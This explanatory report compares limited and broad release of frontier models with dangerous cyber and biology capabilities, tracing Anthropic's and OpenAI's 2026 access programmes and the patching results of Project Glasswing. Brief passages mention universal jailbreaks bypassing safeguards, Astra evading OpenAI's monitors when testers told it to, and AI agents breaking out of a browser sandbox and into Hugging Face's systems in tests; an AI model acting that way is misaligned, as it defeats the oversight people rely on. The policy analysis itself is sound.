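# Restricted access or broad distribution for AI models with dangerous capabilities, and how business models shape the choice

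## What are the ways to release a model that could do serious harm?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. The same model can draft a letter, write a computer program or plan a laboratory experiment. A few companies build such models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China. After training a model, a company must decide who may use it, in what form and on what conditions. That decision becomes a safety question when the model has a dangerous capability, which is an ability that could help someone cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer systems or designing a pathogen.

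In computing, developers worry most about models that find vulnerabilities (flaws in a program that let an outsider in) and write exploits (code that uses such a flaw). Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a model poses a cyber-offence risk if it significantly lowers the barriers for malicious newcomers or significantly raises the damage attacks can do, for instance by automating both steps.

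The evidence on biology is harder to interpret. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review written with guidance from more than 100 experts, describes models that explain how to obtain and construct pathogens and that troubleshoot failed laboratory work. It cites a test in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology protocols. It is uncertain how much this raises the real danger, because an attacker still has to obtain equipment and regulated materials and carry out difficult procedures by hand. Several developers nevertheless added safeguards to their 2025 models because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help a novice make a weapon.

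Some companies write capability thresholds for release into their policies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two, High and Critical. OpenAI does not deploy a model with High capability until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks, and a model with Critical capability also needs safeguards during development. OpenAI's models stayed at High for cybersecurity until August 2026, when the company announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in an upcoming model.

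The dangerous abilities are dual use, meaning they are useful for both protection and attack, so refusing to build or sell anything dangerous would also sacrifice the protective uses. A maintainer, for example, needs to find the flaws in a program before repairing them. Similarly, *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) notes that a system that can identify a harmful biological mechanism may also be able to identify a therapy.

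### Controlling the user or controlling the model

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who types "find vulnerabilities in my code". The request could come from the program's owner, who wants to fix the flaws, or from an intruder who has obtained the program. The correct answer is the same list of flaws in either case.

In a limited release, only organisations or individuals selected by the developer may use the model. This is meant to admit people testing their own software and keep out intruders, without anyone having to judge the wording of each request. But selection does much less to control how the model is used once access is granted. An employee of an approved company could use it against a competitor's software, and a thief with a stolen password would appear to be an approved user. Selection also shuts out honest software owners whom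 the developer has never heard of, along with the intruders.

Under broad distribution, anyone who signs up can use the model, and the developer relies on safeguards, which are technical measures around the model that block, divert, log or limit dangerous use. A common safeguard is a classifier, a separate AI system that reads requests or answers and flags those in a forbidden area. A classifier may well distinguish a request to repair a flaw from a request for a working attack on a named hospital's server. But if an intruder and the system's owner send the same request with the same file, the classifier has very little information to tell them apart, and the developer must either help both or refuse both.

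A fallback softens that choice by handing a flagged request to a weaker model instead of refusing it. Anthropic did this with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Dianne Penn, a head of product at the company, acknowledged that some legitimate security and scientific work would also go to the weaker model. This approach also depends on the safeguards holding. A universal jailbreak, a method that lets a user work with a model as if it had no safeguards, would give anyone who used it the capabilities that a limited release reserves for chosen partners.

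Developers can apply both controls to a single model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September release describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as two configurations of one model with different levels of safeguards. Fable 5.1 is open to general use.

### Six ways to release a model

The table below lists the options from most to least restrictive. The order is rough in the middle, because a product that returns only results may be open to far more people than a trusted-access programme but give each of them much less access to the model.

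| Option | Who uses the model | What the developer can see | What it can change | What it can withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | The developer's own staff | All use, if it logs its staff | Everything | Everything, at once |
| Invited partners | Organisations it has picked | Requests and answers, unless the contract limits this | The model, the safeguards and the terms | One partner's access, or the model |
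| Trusted access | Users who pass checks and so get fewer safeguards | Requests and answers, tied to a checked identity | Who qualifies, and for how much | A user's special status |
| Output-only access | Customers of a product with one fixed task, such as producing a patch | Everything the model does; the customer sees the result | The task and the model behind it | The product, but not results already delivered |
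| Public API with safeguards | Anyone who signs up | Requests and answers, but little about the person | Safeguards and model, for all users together | Accounts, functions or the model |
| Open weights | Anyone who downloads the files | Nothing, once the model runs elsewhere | Only later versions | Nothing that people have already copied |

An API, or application programming interface, lets other people's software send requests to the model. Weights are the numbers, set during training, that a model needs to run, so anyone with a copy of them has the model.

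The last step in the table is therefore the largest. With hosted access, the model stays on computers the developer controls, and every answer passes through them. OpenAI (2024) told the US government in a submission that this had allowed it and Microsoft to detect and disrupt several state-backed hacking groups that were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. If the weights had been public, the groups could have run the models on their own hardware without contacting the company.

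Users of an open-weight model can also remove its safeguards by retraining it on harmful examples or deleting the code that filters its answers. Hosting sites can take a file down, which stops many casual users, but Bengio and colleagues note that copies survive elsewhere and that no developer can make the people who hold them install a correction. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) bases its case for restricting the strongest models on a developer's ability to patch or retire a controlled system after discovering a new danger. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a mathematical comparison of release policies, Commey assumes that sophisticated attackers remove an open model's built-in safeguards. However, he still credits those safeguards with deterring opportunistic misuse.

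Hosted access also has gaps. A customer may negotiate zero data retention, under which the developer keeps no copy of prompts and answers and so has far less to investigate if something goes wrong. Users can also copy part of a model's ability by training a weaker model on its outputs, which is called distillation. Weights can also leak. Stability AI, a maker of image generators, offered Stable Diffusion through a hosted service in 2022 and planned to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days (Solaiman, 2023, *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*). Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft of a model's weights as of December 2025, but judged that AI data centres might not withstand the best-resourced attackers.

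Developers can also move a model from one option in the table to another over time. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview only to selected cyber defenders and providers of critical software, and said it hoped to offer the same level of capability to everyone once it had strong enough safeguards. Commey calls such an early period a defender-first window. In his model, the window gives the chosen defenders an exclusive head start only if they put their protection in place before adversaries obtain a comparable AI model and before the public release.

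### How the options developed

The best-known early case is GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI had trained it to predict the next word in the text of 8 million web pages, and it could continue an opening for several coherent paragraphs. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed the misuses OpenAI feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive social media posts, and spam or phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords). OpenAI withheld the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters, or weights, and published a version about a twelfth of that size. In what it called a staged release, it then published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November.

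The company used the nine months for research. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019) describes partnerships with four research institutions, which received the larger models under a legal agreement, through a secure interface, or both. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The full model scored 6.91 and the next size down 6.72, so releasing the full model added little to the credibility of the text people could generate. More worryingly, a centre for the study of terrorism at the Middlebury Institute was able to retrain GPT-2 to produce propaganda for four extremist ideologies.

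When OpenAI published the full model, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". This finding is weaker than it sounds, because the company had mostly watched public forums, where talk of misuse had declined by May, and it conceded that it could not see what state-backed groups were doing. Withholding the model had also delayed others for only a limited time, since students at two universities had already rebuilt it on their own. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual process but questioned whether it had warranted "all the fanfare".

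The fears about GPT-2 had some basis. The model was hard to steer, and OpenAI expected misuse to become more likely as such systems grew more reliable and coherent. That happened with later models. By 2026, Bengio and colleagues could cite confirmed uses of AI in real influence operations and well-documented uses in scams and fraud. The GPT-2 episode is poor evidence for or against the danger of a much stronger model.

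In August 2019 OpenAI predicted that staged release combined with sharing among partners would become a foundation of responsible publication. But it offered its next model, GPT-3, only through an API, and OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons. Selling access would help pay for its research; the models were too large and expensive for most organisations to run themselves; and a company that hosts a model can respond to misuse, whereas it cannot adjust access to a model it has given away. At first OpenAI admitted only approved customers and reviewed each application before it went live. It was particularly wary of open-ended products that let people generate large amounts of text from any prompt. In November 2021, 17 months after this limited release, OpenAI (2021) moved GPT-3 to broad distribution by abolishing the waiting list, crediting progress with its safeguards.

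In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022), then at the University of Oxford, gave a theory for this practice. A model is both a file, which people can copy and alter, and a tool. A developer can let people use the tool, within limits, while keeping the file. Shevlane argued that releasing part of the file does not work, because no amount of information enables only beneficial uses. His example was DialoGPT, a chatbot that Microsoft researchers published without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because its answers were often offensive. Users could not get any text from the chatbot unless they found substitute code online, which gave them full use of it.

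Structured access needs two kinds of control. Use controls govern who may use the system and for what, and can be built into the model or the procedure for getting access to it. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from altering or rebuilding the model to get around the use controls. Shevlane also recorded an early case of output-only access, in which DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, gave biologists its AlphaFold 2 model's predictions of COVID-19 virus protein structures before it had built any interface to the model.

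An obvious objection is that restricting access concentrates power in the developer's hands. Shevlane replied that governments or independent bodies could set the rules of access, and that open release distributes less power than people assume. Open release leaves each user free to use the technology but gives nobody a say in how others use it. People who already have power may gain most, as when an employer uses AI to surveil workers who can hardly do the same in return. The reply is sound, but the developer still decides the rules until an outside body takes over that role.

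Solaiman, who had led the GPT-2 report and later moved to Hugging Face, which hosts open models, gave that concern more attention. Her gradient has six levels: fully closed, staged, hosted, API, downloadable and fully open. She treated the choice between selected users and the general public as a separate decision. Greater openness makes a system easier for outsiders to audit but harder to control. She warned that selecting users is unreliable once they can download the model, because researchers share files. In her review of releases from 2018 to 2022, she found that closed and restricted language models had become more common after GPT-2, especially among large companies' more powerful models.

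### Five ways to earn money from a model

OpenAI's first reason for the GPT-3 API was revenue, and how a developer earns money may favour one form of release over another. In an enterprise partnership, the developer negotiates a contract with each organisation it chooses, covering price, support and data handling, and so knows who its customer is.

A platform API lets any developer sign up and use the model through their own software. Developers are billed by the token, a fragment of text, so the bill rises with use. Claude Fable 5, for example, launched at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, according to the newsletter article *Behold Mythos!*. Under a flat-rate subscription, a person or an office pays a fixed monthly fee, usually with some cap on use. A heavy user costs the company more to serve than a light one on the same plan.

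With advertising, users pay nothing and other businesses pay to reach them, so income depends on how many people use the product and for how long. A company that releases open weights charges no fee for the model and expects to gain in another part of its business. OpenAI listed brand, recruitment and a community of outside developers who improve the company's technology among the usual motives. Meta, which makes its money from advertising, released its Llama models with open weights.

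Companies often combine several of these release methods. Anthropic sold Fable 5 by subscription and through its API while initially reserving Mythos 5 for selected partners. Every hosted version needs computing capacity. When capacity is scarce, serving one group of customers means giving up revenue or research elsewhere.

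## What did Anthropic and OpenAI do in 2026?

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld its strongest model from the public and gave access to about 50 organisations it had chosen. Meanwhile, OpenAI was selling its latest models to anyone and relaxing the safeguards for people who could show they worked in security. By the end of June, both companies offered a public version with safeguards and a less restricted version for vetted users, and they kept that arrangement through December.

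| Date (2026) | Company | Release | Who got it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 February | OpenAI | GPT-5.3-Codex, with Trusted Access for Cyber | General users; fewer blocks for verified ones |
| 7 April | Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations |
| 14 April | OpenAI | GPT-5.4-Cyber | Vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers |
| 7 May | OpenAI | GPT-5.5-Cyber, in preview | Defenders of critical infrastructure |
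| 2 June | Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview, wider access | About 150 more organisations |
| 9 June | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 | Fable: the public. Mythos: existing partners |
| June | OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | The public, after a staged start |
| 10 August | OpenAI | GPT-5.6-Cyber | Approved users in the Daybreak Red tier |
| 1 September | Anthropic | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Fable: the public. Mythos: vetted partners |
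| 3 September | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | Selected organisations, then paying users within days |
| 5 November | OpenAI | GPT-6 Cyber | Selected Daybreak Red customers |
| 9 November | Anthropic | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Fable: the public. Mythos: vetted organisations |

### OpenAI checks users and Anthropic picks partners

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model it considered its most capable yet at cybersecurity. Ordinary users got the model with automated monitoring and training to refuse clearly malicious requests. OpenAI accepted that these measures would also obstruct honest security work, so it let people who verified their identity do more of that work without interruption. It also ran an invitation-only programme for teams that needed more permissive models. OpenAI expected many models with similar abilities, some with open weights,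 to become widely available soon, and wanted its best tools to reach defenders first.

Two months later Anthropic instead restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview. On 7 April it announced Project Glasswing, which gave the model to 11 launch partners and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The partners included Apple, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and Google, a competitor in frontier models. Anthropic wrote in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that the model could beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and that it had already found thousands of serious ones. The company expected such abilities to spread soon, possibly to people with no commitment to using them safely.

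Anthropic also said that giving access to a short list of partners could protect many people who never use the model, because the partners would repair systems that make up a large share of what attackers can target. The company did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. It intended to test new safeguards on a less dangerous Claude Opus model before releasing models of Mythos Preview's class to everyone.

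On 14 April, a week after the Glasswing announcement, OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse security work less often and to analyse compiled programs without their source code. OpenAI also said it would widen Trusted Access for Cyber to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, although GPT-5.4-Cyber went to a smaller group at first. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described OpenAI as shifting from restricting what models can do to verifying who gets their most sensitive abilities.

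### A head start or democratised access

Anthropic wanted to give defenders "a head start", as it wrote in *Claude Project Glasswing*. The software flaws already exist, some of them decades old, and attackers will eventually have models that can find them. Defenders who search the code first can repair it before then. For this purpose, giving the maintainers of widely used software early access matters much more than how many other people get the model.

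OpenAI was more concerned with the defenders a short invitation list would miss. Its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) lists "democratized access" first among the company's principles and defines the goal as making the tools "as widely available as possible while preventing misuse". OpenAI would use identity checks and other objective criteria to decide who gets the more sensitive abilities, with software eventually doing more of the checking. Under this approach, a small organisation that runs a public service should not need an invitation to get good tools.

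OpenAI considered it neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It did not name Anthropic, but the criticism fits a programme whose members Anthropic had chosen. Two days later, OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) added a condition to the company's principle: access should "scale with trust, validation, and safeguards".

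The companies' practices were more alike than their statements suggest. OpenAI vetted the first users of GPT-5.4-Cyber. Anthropic said it eventually wanted to deploy widely, and it had already promised a verification programme for security professionals whose work the upcoming safeguards would disrupt.

Differences between the models may also explain part of the contrast. OpenAI rated GPT-5.4 High for cybersecurity, one level below Critical, and considered its existing safeguards sufficient for broad release. Anthropic had judged that no existing safeguards were sufficient for Mythos Preview, according to Axios. The companies use different scales, so we cannot infer from these judgements how much the models differed. OpenAI's conduct in the autumn is better evidence, because by then it had a model it rated Critical.

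### Three levels of access to GPT-5.5

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in late April and on 7 May described three levels of access to it. Most people got the model with standard safeguards. Verified defenders got the same model with more precise safeguards, which blocked less of their work. A small group responsible for critical infrastructure got a preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber, the most permissive of the three.

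OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates the access levels with a published flaw in React Server Components, a tool for building websites. When a user asks for a working exploit to demonstrate the flaw, standard GPT-5.5 refuses and suggests safer help, such as a scanner that detects vulnerable versions. GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access writes the exploit and a vulnerable server to test it on. When the user then asks to run the attack against a live web address, GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access declines, while GPT-5.5-Cyber builds the attack and successfully runs it on a test service.

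OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse fewer security tasks, and did not intend it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. The restriction therefore limited who could use a model with fewer refusals, while the public already had access to most of the underlying capability behind safeguards. OpenAI released the full version on 22 June. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) again used the language of democratisation, this time about repairing vulnerable software.

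### Fable and Mythos are one model

Anthropic first added about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries to its list of partners, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Mythos' *Project Glasswing*, an independent web page, dates the expansion to 2 June and puts the new total at about 200.

A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to its Glasswing partners. The two were the same underlying model with different safeguards, as were the later 5.1 versions. Fable 5 had classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation attempts, and its fallback was the older Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic lifted some of these safeguards on Mythos 5 for users it had approved.

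For most work, the public Fable models perform almost as well as Mythos, and a programmer who never works on security or biology loses very little by using them. Anthropic reported from early data that more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no fallback, and that in those sessions Fable 5 performed effectively as well as Mythos 5. The 5.2 versions were also close on a test of scientific research, where Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. Anthropic attributed the gap to tasks on which Fable's safeguards intervened.

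The name "Mythos 5" also covered more than one set of permissions. Anthropic lifted the cybersecurity safeguards for Glasswing partners. It planned to lift the biology and chemistry safeguards for a small number of life scientists, but keep the cybersecurity safeguards in place for them.

The public release came only nine weeks after the Glasswing announcement. Anthropic said this was because its safeguards had become robust enough, the condition it had set in April. But it also wanted to release Fable quickly, so it accepted safeguards that sent most biology and chemistry questions to the weaker model. It called the launch a step towards bringing advanced AI to as many users as possible, which is close to what OpenAI had said in April.

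Anthropic suspended Mythos 5 and Fable 5 later in June. It restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations after the US government lifted export controls on the model, and also brought back Fable 5.

By then both companies had two tiers of access. OpenAI had started with models that anyone could use and added more permissive versions for vetted users, while Anthropic had started with a model for selected partners and added a public version.

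### OpenAI reaches its Critical threshold

OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol, its main model of the summer, High for cybersecurity. On 7 August it announced that its next model, Astra, might be Critical. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model is Critical if, without human help, it can find flaws unknown to the software's makers and write working exploits for them, at every level of severity and in many well-protected critical systems. A model is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from start to finish, given only a general goal.

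OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. It still said it wanted to deploy such models "responsibly and broadly", so a Critical rating did not rule out public release.

Three days later OpenAI reorganised its programme for defenders, now called Daybreak, into two tiers. Daybreak Blue offered general models with fewer safeguards, and Daybreak Red offered specialised models, including the new GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI tested how often each version would respond to advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits together. In OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), it reported these results:

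| Version | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber with Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Daybreak Blue removed the filters around GPT-5.6 Sol but left the refusals OpenAI had trained into the model. Removing the filters was enough for tasks such as reviewing code or analysing malware. But Blue made almost no difference for the most advanced work, for which defenders needed Red.

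OpenAI had also trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to be better at some tasks. It beat GPT-5.6 Sol at turning known vulnerabilities into working exploits, but did worse on a test of finding and reporting flaws. OpenAI attributed the worse result to shorter, less detailed reports.

Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders had found that frontier models often refused their requests. It also reported that OpenAI would let companies including Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks build its models into their security products. All three were launch partners in Glasswing, so some large security firms now had privileged access to models from both Anthropic and OpenAI.

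On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical. In tests led by experts, the model had broken out of a well-protected browser and run commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks to strengthen its protections. Some guarded against human attackers and others against the model itself, because AI agents in an earlier OpenAI test had broken into the systems of the model-hosting company Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concludes that the new safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough for release. Advanced cybersecurity work was to begin with a small group of testers.

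The release followed two days later. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra would go first to selected Daybreak organisations and then, "in the coming days", to paying ChatGPT customers and API developers. The selected organisations would get access days before the public, compared with the nine weeks between Mythos Preview and Fable 5. OpenAI went ahead even though its *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers instructed it to try.

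OpenAI was more cautious with GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained further for security work, which it announced on 5 November (OpenAI, *GPT‑6 Cyber*). It first gave the model to a selected group within the Daybreak Red tier and planned to extend it to the rest of the tier. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) attributed the limit to concern that malicious users could make their attacks much more powerful with the model. GPT-6 Cyber wrote working exploits for 948 known Linux vulnerabilities, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical*, 2026).

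This was close to what Anthropic had done in April, and it supports the view that the strength of the models explained much of the early contrast. But OpenAI still sold Astra, a model it also rated Critical, to the public with safeguards, while Anthropic had offered no public version of Mythos Preview.

Anthropic, meanwhile, made its process for deciding who got access more systematic. When it released the 5.1 versions on 1 September, it still limited Mythos to vetted partners, mainly in cybersecurity and life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). On 6 October it expanded its Cyber Verification Program to three tiers that security teams could apply for, and moved existing Glasswing members into one of them, Specialized Access.

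### The position in December 2026

Anthropic's public model in December was Fable 5.2. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says the model's cybersecurity and biology safeguards made it possible to release it to all users. In practice this meant paying users, as Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the subscription plans and the API. GPT-6 Astra had also launched only for paying customers. Organisations could apply for Mythos 5.2 through a verification programme for cybersecurity or one for life sciences.

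OpenAI's access rules varied by model. At the end of November, OpenAI listed GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna among the models that refused fewer requests under Daybreak Blue. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra kept its standard safeguards under Blue, and only Red customers could have them reduced. GPT-6 Cyber required a separate approval in addition to Red.

These rules departed somewhat from the April principles. In August OpenAI had said that both approved individuals and organisations could have access to Red. By the end of November individuals could apply only for Blue, although a few had Red as an exception. Independent researchers therefore could not apply for the less restricted versions of OpenAI's strongest models, however good their credentials. OpenAI also considered an applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely. The company has to judge this itself, and it seems hard to replace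 that judgement with an objective check.

Some differences between the companies remained. OpenAI still accepted applications from individuals for its lower tier, whereas Anthropic offered Mythos only to organisations. Anthropic's programmes covered both biology and cybersecurity, while Daybreak covered only cybersecurity. Fable's safeguards usually passed a request to a weaker model, whereas OpenAI's could refuse it, or pause or stop the task.

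The companies also built their restricted versions differently, which affects what an attacker could gain from the public ones. Fable and Mythos are the same model, so an attacker who got past all of Fable's safeguards would have Mythos. GPT-6 Cyber received extra training that Astra did not, so an attacker who got past all of Astra's safeguards would have a model that OpenAI rates Critical, but would still lack whatever that training added.

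## What does a limited release achieve, and where does it fail?

A developer makes a limited release to give defenders a head start on attackers. Anthropic tried this in April 2026 with Project Glasswing and has since published enough figures for outsiders to judge much of the result.

### How Glasswing works

Anthropic looked for organisations whose software many others depend on, because one repair there protects every user who updates. When it added about 150 organisations in June, it chose ones where a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The new members came from industries with few organisations in the first group, including power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware.

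Each new partner also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access, because an intruder could reach the model through a poorly protected partner. Anthropic did not specify those requirements in its announcement.

Searching large programs with a frontier model is expensive, so Anthropic promised partners up to $100 million in usage credits. After that, they would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, two and a half times the launch price of Claude Fable 5. Anthropic also donated $4 million to groups that support open-source software, which anyone may read and reuse and which volunteers often maintain. It gave $2.5 million to two security initiatives, Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, through the Linux Foundation, and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation.

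The partners then search their own code and the open-source code they rely on. Someone has to confirm each flaw, then write, test and release a patch (a correction to the program), and users have to install it. By convention, whoever finds a flaw keeps the details secret for 90 days, or for about 45 days after a patch comes out, so that users have time to update. Anthropic follows this convention for the flaws it finds itself.

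### What a head start is worth

The head start is worth something only if defenders find the flaws, fix them and get the fixes installed before a comparable model reaches attackers. For a large number of flaws, this is a simple subtraction:

flaws left open = flaws at the start − (flaws fixed per month × months of lead)

In an example with invented numbers, the partners' software contains 10,000 flaws, they fix 1,000 a month, and attackers get a comparable model after six months. By then the partners have fixed 6,000 flaws, and 4,000 are still open.

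A fix protects users only once they have installed it. If installation takes a month, the fixes from the sixth month come too late and 5,000 flaws remain open. If the partners fix only 500 flaws a month and users install the fixes at once, 7,000 remain open. A model that finds flaws twice as fast doesn't change these figures if the repair teams are already working at full capacity.

Counting the unrepaired flaws can overstate the danger, because maintainers can repair the worst ones first. But an attacker may need only one open flaw, programmers keep writing new code with new flaws, and the attacker's model may find flaws that the defenders' model missed.

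Pancake, the pseudonymous maintainer of radare2, a free program for analysing software, used early access to OpenAI's Daybreak programme to search his code and fixed every problem it found. *Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models then found 372 more. Fixing every flaw that one model finds does not make a program safe from the next model.

### More than 10,000 serious flaws

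On 22 May, about six weeks after the launch, Anthropic reported that its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Most partners had found hundreds each, and several said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's delivery network, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them high or critical. Its staff considered the false-alarm rate lower than that of human testers.

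Mozilla is the clearest case of the plan working. While testing Mythos Preview, it found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older Claude model. Mozilla owns the code and could assign many people to the repairs. According to pancake, the work took more than 100 developers roughly two months.

The total of 10,000 is harder to interpret because Anthropic did not say who rated the severity of the partners' flaws or how many of them the partners had fixed. It withheld the details to avoid helping attackers, which is reasonable, but outsiders cannot check the figure as a result. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), an article on a German AI site, points out that Anthropic's public records omit flaws that companies such as Microsoft or Cisco find in their own products and quietly repair.

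We know much more about Anthropic's own search of open-source software, which it ran alongside the partners' work. By May it had scanned more than 1,000 projects with Mythos Preview. The scans turned up 23,019 possible vulnerabilities, of which the model rated 6,202 high or critical. Six outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, then tried to reproduce 1,752 of these serious ones and reassessed their severity. They judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real, but only 1,094 (62.4%) to be as serious as the model had estimated.

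The model was usually right that a flaw existed, but much less reliable about how serious it was. If the partners' total relied on the model's own ratings, and those ratings were wrong as often as they were in open-source code, about 6,200 of the 10,000 flaws would be serious, which is still a very large number to find in such a short time.

### Why patching became the bottleneck

Anthropic publishes a running count of its open-source findings. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) listed the number of reports and patches on 22 May, and Anthropic (2026) updated the count on 2 November. The November figures include findings from other Claude models.

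| Open-source findings, all severities | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible vulnerabilities found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |

Between those dates, Anthropic's reports grew by about 650 a month and known patches by about 100 a month, so the number of reports without a known patch rose from 1,499 to 4,458. Some of those reports are mistaken or describe minor problems, but the patch rate is still far below the 1,000 a month in the illustrative case. Anthropic counts a flaw as patched when the maintainer releases a fix, whether or not users have installed it.

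In May Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Many reports were still within the 90-day window, some maintainers fixed flaws without announcing it, and the people who do this work were already overloaded. The first reason no longer applies to the early reports, because their windows had all closed by late August. Even if all 629 patches had gone to the 1,596 flaws reported by May, maintainers would have fixed fewer than 40% of them. The true share may be slightly higher, because Anthropic later removed duplicates from its totals.

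Overload explains more of the delay. Serious bugs found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to report more slowly because they needed time to design fixes. Checking the findings is also slow. By November, the outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 possible vulnerabilities, and Anthropic said it had yet to report many confirmed flaws to maintainers because it lacked the capacity.

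Anthropic responded in October by launching OSS Scanner, a free service that sends unchecked vulnerability reports to the maintainers of open-source projects that choose to join. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) explains that human checking had become the bottleneck. Maintainers now get results faster but have to weed out the false alarms themselves.

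Maintainers' experiences have differed widely. pancake received his 372 reports in a single email at one in the morning, each with instructions for reproducing the problem, and found no false positives. But he maintains radare2 largely alone, as a hobby, and its policy is to publish and fix known vulnerabilities within 24 hours. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, got much less out of the service. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reported that Stenberg had received 45 reports from Anthropic and examined 34, concluding that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities and confirming six as low in severity.

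Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, gives the harshest assessment of the programme. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), he counted only 217 fixes, and only 15 since early September. As KIberblick explains, the 217 are the entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings. The dashboard's figure of 629 also includes flaws that maintainers repaired without replying to the report, so it is the better measure of total repairs, but it is still only about 12% of the flaws reported.

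Garrity also noted that the number of duplicates in the ledger had jumped from two to more than 1,600 in two months. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own, so the jump shows poor sorting at Anthropic. It is little evidence for Garrity's interpretation that other people were finding and fixing the flaws while Anthropic's reports waited, which would be a serious problem for a programme built on a head start.

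Garrity could trace 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic. Attackers had exploited only two of them, so he doubts that the flaws were of much use to attackers. But a successful defensive programme would produce the same result, because its purpose is to repair flaws before anyone exploits them, so the figure can't settle whether the flaws were useful to attackers.

Repair went faster where organisations were fixing their own code. In May, Anthropic reported that business customers had patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks with Claude Security, which ran on the generally available Claude Opus 4.7. By then, maintainers had patched 97 of the open-source flaws Anthropic had reported to them. The comparison is rough because we do not know how serious the customers' flaws were, but it suggests that staff with the authority to change the code mattered more than the most powerful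 model.

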